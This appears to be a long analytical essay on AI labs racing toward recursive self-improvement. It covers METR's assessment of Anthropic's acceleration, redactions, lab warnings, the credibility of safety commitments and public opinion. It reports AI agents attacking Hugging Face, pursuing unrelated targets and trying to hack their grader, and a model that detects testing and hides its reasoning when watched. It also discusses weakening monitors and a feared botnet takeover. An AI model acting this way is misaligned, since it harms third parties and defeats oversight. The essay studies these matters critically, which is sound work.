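Competition between AI labs doesn't depend on official announcements. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set its newest internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. If a rumour was enough to prompt this, silence would not have stopped the labs from racing each other. But the story also suggests that a lab tries harder when it hears what a rival can do.

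This evidence supports the claim that the labs would have automated much of their research even in secret, but it doesn't show how hard they would have pushed. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have aimed for an automated researcher by a particular month, or raised as much money for the chips to run one. Altman had also written publicly about "larval" self-improvement before the interviews took place, so even this evidence comes from a period when the labs were already discussing the subject openly.

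The abstract of Field and colleagues' paper reports that 20 of 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the gravest AI risks. Eighteen said it would worsen other AI risks, and 17 feared that institutions could not keep up. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a lower count from a chart in Field's paper, where 14 of the 25 rated it a serious or primary risk. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts for that chart and did not choose their interviewees at random, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that most interviewees were worried on either count.

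### What goes wrong in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns on AI safety, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at essentially all intellectual work. In his view, if a company builds AGI in secret, only a small group of insiders can judge whether it is under control, and outside experts can't point out the insiders' mistakes. He also warned that secrecy would leave enormous power with whoever runs the project, and nobody else would know to contest it.

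Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, raised the same two dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report about internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. Like Ord, Apollo worried that a misaligned model might pass its faults on to its successors. It also warned that the company could grow more powerful without anyone noticing. Apollo found almost no rules that covered this stage. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that rules that take effect only when a company releases a model don't cover the period in which the model is already doing AI research.

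Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected the labs to keep such models for internal use, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. (The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected labs or governments to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use, but Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts.) The most common reason for keeping models internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned computing power, since whatever a lab uses to serve customers is unavailable for its own research.

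Complete secrecy is unlikely, however. Frontier labs have to raise billions of dollars a year, and one startup founder told Field and colleagues that this requires showing investors growing revenue. Other interviewees mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting. If the labs had never announced their goal, investors, rivals and well-connected journalists would probably have known about it anyway, but the public and most legislators would have known much less.

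Outsiders who knew a company's goals still couldn't see much of its work. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was for internal use only. Hindustan Times reports that nobody noticed the attack at first. In September, outside researchers said they had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were also behind an attack on a software service in May. By then OpenAI had been publishing its ambitions for nearly a year. Secret work escapes outside checks, but work at a company with a well-known goal can escape them too if the company keeps its models internal.

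### What secrecy protects

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because he expected their effects to differ. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably do good. He was more worried about source code and science, and possibly capabilities, because sharing them could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives.

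If the leading lab is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, it can use a safety method that delays it by six months and still come first. If publishing its research shrinks that lead to three months, it can no longer use the method without falling behind. Secrecy gives the leader more time, although nothing forces it to spend that time on safety.

When Bostrom supported openness about goals, he was thinking mainly of what a project wants to achieve with advanced AI, whose interests it would serve and how its owners would govern it. People can then support the projects whose aims they share, and a competitor that expects to benefit from another's success has less reason to cut corners. OpenAI's announced target of an automated researcher by March 2028 specifies a capability and a date. Rivals learn how soon OpenAI hopes to get there, but the public learns almost nothing about who would control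 the result. In Bostrom's scheme, the announcement therefore belongs at least partly under openness about capabilities, which he was unsure about.

### Where a stated aim leads outsiders

Field and colleagues found their interviewees divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One nonprofit researcher said that the more precisely a regulator defines such a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to detect. Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They usually meant mandatory reporting on how far AI had automated research, and information about how companies use their models internally. A company's statement of its aims provides neither, though it can help people see why they should ask for both.

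The labs now talk more about RSI, but they have not become easier to examine. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, and that companies disclose little about how they train them. In October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026), published in TIME, covered a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. TIME presented it as a "rare look" at that work, almost a year after OpenAI had announced its target dates.

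Outsiders know which questions to ask when a lab states its aim. Once a lab says it is automating its own research, an obvious question is how much faster the research is going. METR, the nonprofit whose finding about Anthropic appeared above, spent eleven weeks at the company trying to answer that question.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training records, headcounts and internal surveys. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving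 its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many test results into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, which means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. This estimate depends a good deal on how METR does the calculation.

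| Measure of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, central estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speed-up look larger than it is. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

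METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's present acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun increasing its training compute more quickly. If Anthropic is now going twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

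Anthropic's staff gave a much more dramatic account. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and a researcher who finishes one part of a job 12 times faster may still have to wait for the other parts.

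METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times as more information arrived. The staff it interviewed mostly used AI as an assistant, though there were some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. The assessment is good evidence that partial RSI has sped up work at one lab, but much weaker evidence about when full RSI might arrive.

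Specialists outside the labs knew what the labs were trying to do, but some still didn't expect AI research to speed up much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's released models could still be read as showing steady progress apart from a jump at Mythos, but the unreleased ones made that reading hard to maintain. The labs' openness about their aim told specialists what to look for, but they needed access to unreleased models to see how much progress the labs had made.

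### What Anthropic kept back

Readers of METR's report still can't see most of what METR saw. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It also published a list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive and put some subjects off limits in the interviews.

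Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" and so increase the risk METR was worried about. Bostrom has the same worry about openness in science, and it may well be right. But McCandlish also said that the information was commercially sensitive, and a company that cared only about its lead would have removed much the same material.

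Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models is a stronger reason to be uneasy about leaving these decisions to the company. Anthropic published one version and gave METR a private one. In the public version, it described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

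The public wording was not false, but it left out how close the company thought it might be. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning system is meant to report that possibility, but readers of the public version would have had no good way to discover it.

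METR (2026) also found problems with Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but said the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Outside reviewers caught a weak argument in February and a misleading summary in August, so their work adds something that a company's own disclosures do not.

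All these reviews depended on Anthropic's permission, and they provide no direct evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They also require the public to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell AI models, but nobody without the same access can check its reasoning. One way to narrow this gap would be for the US Congress to subpoena the complete report, as thezvi suggests, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving rival labs a guide.

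### Auditing what researchers understand

An inspector with full access might still find that nobody at the lab can explain the work. Bodkin and colleagues think this will become a danger well before AI research is too difficult for people to follow, because there will be too much of it to read. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code.

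Their remedy is a "comprehension audit", which resembles an oral examination. An independent auditor picks a piece of work that has changed the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment. The people responsible must explain it without help from AI. They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and how they carried out the work, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably. The team can divide this knowledge among its members, as long as somebody understands each important part.

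If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work, and the lab can't release anything that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release models, and the lab would have to withdraw earlier releases. These consequences are the main difference from the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how much research AI does. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said at what value it would slow down.

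The audits could also ease the conflict over redactions. An auditor inside the lab can report whether a team passed or failed without publishing the training method the team was asked to explain. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, but that judgement would have a fixed consequence.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes continued work depend on such a test, and theirs is so far only a proposal. A team might prepare well for the test and then go back to approving code without reading it. People who understand a training method can also miss a fault in the model it produces, and by design the audit doesn't test for such faults. The larger obstacle is that the rule would forbid full RSI, because sooner or later nobody on the staff could explain the result. A lab that took the audits seriously would have to stop before that point,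 and would be relying on its rivals to stop as well.

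## Whether a company can credibly warn about what it is building

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned, with growing urgency, that the systems they are building could escape human control. Most outsiders can't check these warnings directly, so they ask what the companies stand to gain when deciding how far to believe them, though a warning can be true whatever the motive.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

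Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. When a climber shouts that the rope is fraying, her partner believes her because they would fall together. A car dealer who says the engine is sound is harder to believe, because he profits from the sale even if it isn't. An AI company is in both positions. Its staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but the company also makes money when people think its products are powerful.

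A costly signal is an action that would not be worthwhile for someone who was bluffing. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. A degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting. The action has to be more worthwhile for the honest than for bluffers. If two companies each delay a model by six weeks, they may lose the same revenue, but the one that really fears the model gets some safety in return.

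An example with invented numbers shows why a delay can be stronger evidence of worry than a warning. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company is worried. A worried company would publish a warning 90% of the time, and an unworried one that wanted attention would do so 60% of the time. After the warning, the chance that the company is worried rises only to 60%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the company then delays its next model, which a worried company would do 30% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time, the chance rises to 90%, because 0.6 × 0.3 is nine times 0.4 × 0.05. Each action is evidence of worry only to the extent that a worried company was more likely to take it than an unworried one, however alarming the warning sounded.

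Statements against the speaker's interest are more believable for a similar reason. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

### Whether the warnings were against interest

A company's warning that its product may become uncontrollable sounds damaging, but it also signals to customers and investors that the product is extremely capable. Fortune (2026) compares Amodei's warnings with the airline industry's experience of talking about safety, and concludes that voicing a fear about yourself can do more harm than saying nothing. The people an AI company most needs are engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, and Fortune says Amodei's warnings worked well with them.

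The warnings also came while the companies were trying to raise money. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft prospectus for a share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says the most cynical reading of Amodei's essay is that it was a marketing ploy for the sale.

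A desire for regulation could be another motive for a company's warnings. Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A speed limit on every lab would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, so a leading company can ask for one without acting against its interest.

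But the warnings include admissions of problems as well as claims about power. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that poor filtering of broken training environments partly caused incidents at Anthropic. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable. These admissions make the companies look less competent rather than making their products sound more impressive, and a business customer could reasonably hold that against them. They are therefore better evidence of sincerity than any forecast of superintelligence.

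### Pachocki's warning

On 6 September 2026, the day OpenAI said it had built its research intern, Pachocki published his case for "extreme caution". He wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that AI could keep progressing at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki's main worry is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, not by designing its behaviour directly, and then run experiments to find out how it behaves. One way to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training, but this depends on which situations the training covered. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits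 the company had tried to teach them. Another way is to train a model on examples of good conduct, but he warns that further training on very hard goals can teach such a model to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants governments to turn the companies' own safety policies into mandatory standards, with auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

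The commitment that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes on the company's behalf is much vaguer than his diagnosis. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he names no threshold and no outsider who would decide when that was needed. He thinks the field may need to slow down and doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for it, but he writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

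### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

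Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could make good use of a pause. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

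He did not ask labs to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Infobae, the second step would need an exemption from US antitrust law, because competitors normally can't agree to slow down. For the third, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on RSI, comparing it to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the data centre could tell the difference, but only in countries that allow them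 in.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes him explaining that although the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' findings, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

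Infobae called this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to let others monitor it. Every part of the plan that would slow AI down depended on somebody else. Jacob Coxon had said much the same when he resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier, and NDTV reported in September that he left before his equity vested. Leaving then made his warning a costly signal in a way that Amodei's was not at that point.

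### What the companies did next

Anthropic announced the arrangement with evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require redactions like those it later made to METR's assessment.

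METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic says it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The company bars its evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially, but it still chooses them. Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

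CNA also carried a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR had begun its assessment of Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so at least some of the access he promised already existed. Still, the promise produced a useful finding from METR, that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A company that wanted only good publicity would not have welcomed that finding.

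On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the labs with letting evaluators in, but says they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, because the labs have intellectual property to hide. In Anthropic's case, the published exclusions support this.

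On 30 November Anthropic went beyond letting itself be monitored when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, no safety incident had forced the delay. Anthropic said it had used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

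A six-week delay hurts a company, because customers and researchers can go elsewhere. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to consider the delay a serious sacrifice. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

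Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before any new model that advances the frontier can work on improving the capabilities of future models, although the model can do safety research straight away. In Ord's mathematics, a minimum time per round like this rules out infinite growth in a finite time. But the limit is loose, since a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds of self-improvement a year if training took no time. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six rounds. Anthropic could adopt the longer wait itself but has so far chosen the shorter one, saying that it may lengthen it over time.

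It is harder to say whether OpenAI has kept Pachocki's promise, because "as needed" is so vague. The company did pause training of its latest models later in September, according to the Associated Press. But it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only days before Pachocki's essay. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. She also says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. He may be right, but that is a lower standard than showing that Astra is safe.

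### The promise Anthropic dropped

Before 2026 Anthropic had made a much stronger commitment. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safety levels loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories, with stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised that, regardless of what other companies did, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could put the required precautions in place.

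The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new terms Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies mainly on published safety plans and regular risk reports. This makes METR's complaint about the August risk report more serious, because these reports are part of what replaced the promise.

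Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a real problem, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023. A promise to pause alone signals commitment precisely because rivals might not pause too. Anthropic benefited from the credibility of that promise for more than two years, then withdrew it as the models became more dangerous.

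Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She had always had a low opinion of the policy, which she thought paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the ordinary errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. Rodriguez notes that its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' commitments are thus weakest when a less careful rival is catching up, which is when people outside the companies most need them.

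Nine months after the revision, Anthropic delayed a model on its own, so it has recently shown more restraint than its policy clearly requires. But it chose when to delay and for how long to suit itself, whereas the old promise would have applied at times the company did not choose.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sharpest public attack on Anthropic's credibility came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* points out that Anthropic itself warns of self-improving AI slipping out of human control and putting too much power in a few hands, and says the company nevertheless "races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a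 safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute, whose leaders signed the statement, issued a press release quoting a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the version on the statement's website.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and The National counted at least 80 signatories. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Several people who want to stop or pause the development of superintelligence signed, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. So did Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name Beff Jezos, founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, as saying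 that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

Signing a statement doesn't bind anyone to act either, and some signatories have business interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. A single hidden motive is less likely, though, because the signatories range from Verdon, who wants AI to go faster, to Soares, who wants it to stop, and the two have little to gain from the same lie. But that range also makes the statement less useful as advice, since people who agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy can still want opposite things from it.

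The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its policy, but "quietly" is unfair, because it published the new version and the press reported it at once. The charge of racing depends partly on what RSI means. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who accuses the company of wearing "two faces" by warning the public about RSI while boasting about it to investors. Anthropic can answer that it warns about full RSI and promotes the benefits of partial RSI. In November Amodei called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker. This distinction clears Anthropic of contradicting itself, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that partial RSI leads to full RSI.

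Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's request for comment. In September, a spokesperson had answered similar criticism by telling City AM that the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful and verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

### The case for cautious developers at the frontier

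Anthropic's fuller answer is the argument its founders built the company on. Amodei (2026) sets it out at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published twelve days after the statement. Since several companies and countries can build powerful AI, he thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it. A careful company at the frontier can develop safety techniques that others adopt, publish evidence about the risks, and show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

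Amodei's best example is hiring. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This supports the critics' point that a reputation for safety brings Anthropic talented staff. But Amodei intends safety to be profitable, since companies copy what makes money. In his view, the plan works because Anthropic's principles and interests overlap.

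Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators is some evidence for this argument. He probably wouldn't have made it so quickly if a campaign group had proposed them, because OpenAI doesn't compete with campaign groups for staff and customers. But admitting a few evaluators is a small burden, and the argument also has to hold for measures that are much more burdensome.

Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the others, but he concedes the strategy's main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that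 nobody could build AI safely.

thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and that it draws others into both. If even the best practices in the industry are far from adequate, this is a bad bargain. Amodei also acknowledges that a company can pull others upwards without being in the lead, which weakens the case for taking it. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes that careful companies can build superintelligence safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that they couldn't. The promise to stop depends on that discovery. A company that expects to learn of the danger in time needs to say what evidence would change its mind, and the 2023 policy came closer to doing that than the essay does.

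### Insincere, or sincere and ineffective

Critics of the warnings often conflate two charges that need different evidence: that the companies don't believe what they say, and that they believe it but carry on anyway.

The charge of insincerity is the weaker one. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Pachocki was worrying about how to alert people when OpenAI's reasoning models were still an internal project. Both men's essays contain admissions that embarrass their companies. Anthropic repeated part of the warning in its share prospectus, where false statements can bring legal liability. Outsiders can also check some of the claims without trusting anyone's motives. METR confirmed that Anthropic was speeding up and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Readers still have to take Amodei's botnet forecast and Pachocki's unpublished "internal results" largely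 on trust.

The charge that sincere warnings change little is better supported, because competition can reward a chief executive for continuing even when he believes his own warning. Rodriguez argues that each week a company delays gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think it would be safer if everyone did. Amodei largely agrees, and thezvi quotes him saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

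Anthropic's delay shows that the pressure is not absolute, but also that one company's restraint may achieve little. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic could lose six weeks of progress in a year and still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it used to. The loss is probably smaller, because its researchers can work on other things while pretraining is delayed. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

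## What governments, the public and AI workers did after the warnings

If competition keeps a worried company from slowing down, the pressure to slow down has to come from outside the company. Defenders of openness expect that pressure to come once people know what the companies are building. For this to work, the public has to hear the warning, somebody has to act on it, and the action has to lower the risk. Any of these steps can fail. For example, Congress could pass a law that doesn't cover the most dangerous work.

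In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who had ignored years of statements may have reacted to the break-in rather than to the warnings. The order of events is therefore important for judging what effect the warnings had.

### What the public thought

Many Americans disliked the idea of superintelligence long before OpenAI set a date for an automated researcher. In early September 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in the poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

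YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, the month a widely publicised statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The interviews ended on 27 October, the day before Altman and Pachocki announced their target dates, so respondents could not have been reacting to those dates or to the incidents of 2026.

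Many people who gave these answers were probably expressing general unease rather than a considered forecast. In the same poll, 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have called that likely and also called it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control.

CBS News and YouGov also found widespread unease when they interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei's essay. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down as well.

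The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults from 24 to 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) adds that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the pace was too fast. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither.

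These questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed between 2023 and 2026. They cover superintelligence, speed and control, but not AI that builds better AI. The public was clearly worried by autumn 2026, but it had been worried before, and there is little sign that it had taken in the companies' particular warning.

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the poll combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. People can oppose data centres because of noise or higher electricity bills without having any view on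 recursive self-improvement.

### Washington before July 2026

Officials seem to have paid little attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI) at first. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* predicted that anyone who raised RSI in Washington or Westminster would probably meet "chuckles and Skynet jokes" (Skynet is the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films). By then OpenAI's target dates had been public for more than four months. OpenAI had also said its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped build itself, and an Anthropic researcher had told TIME that RSI in the broadest sense was already happening.

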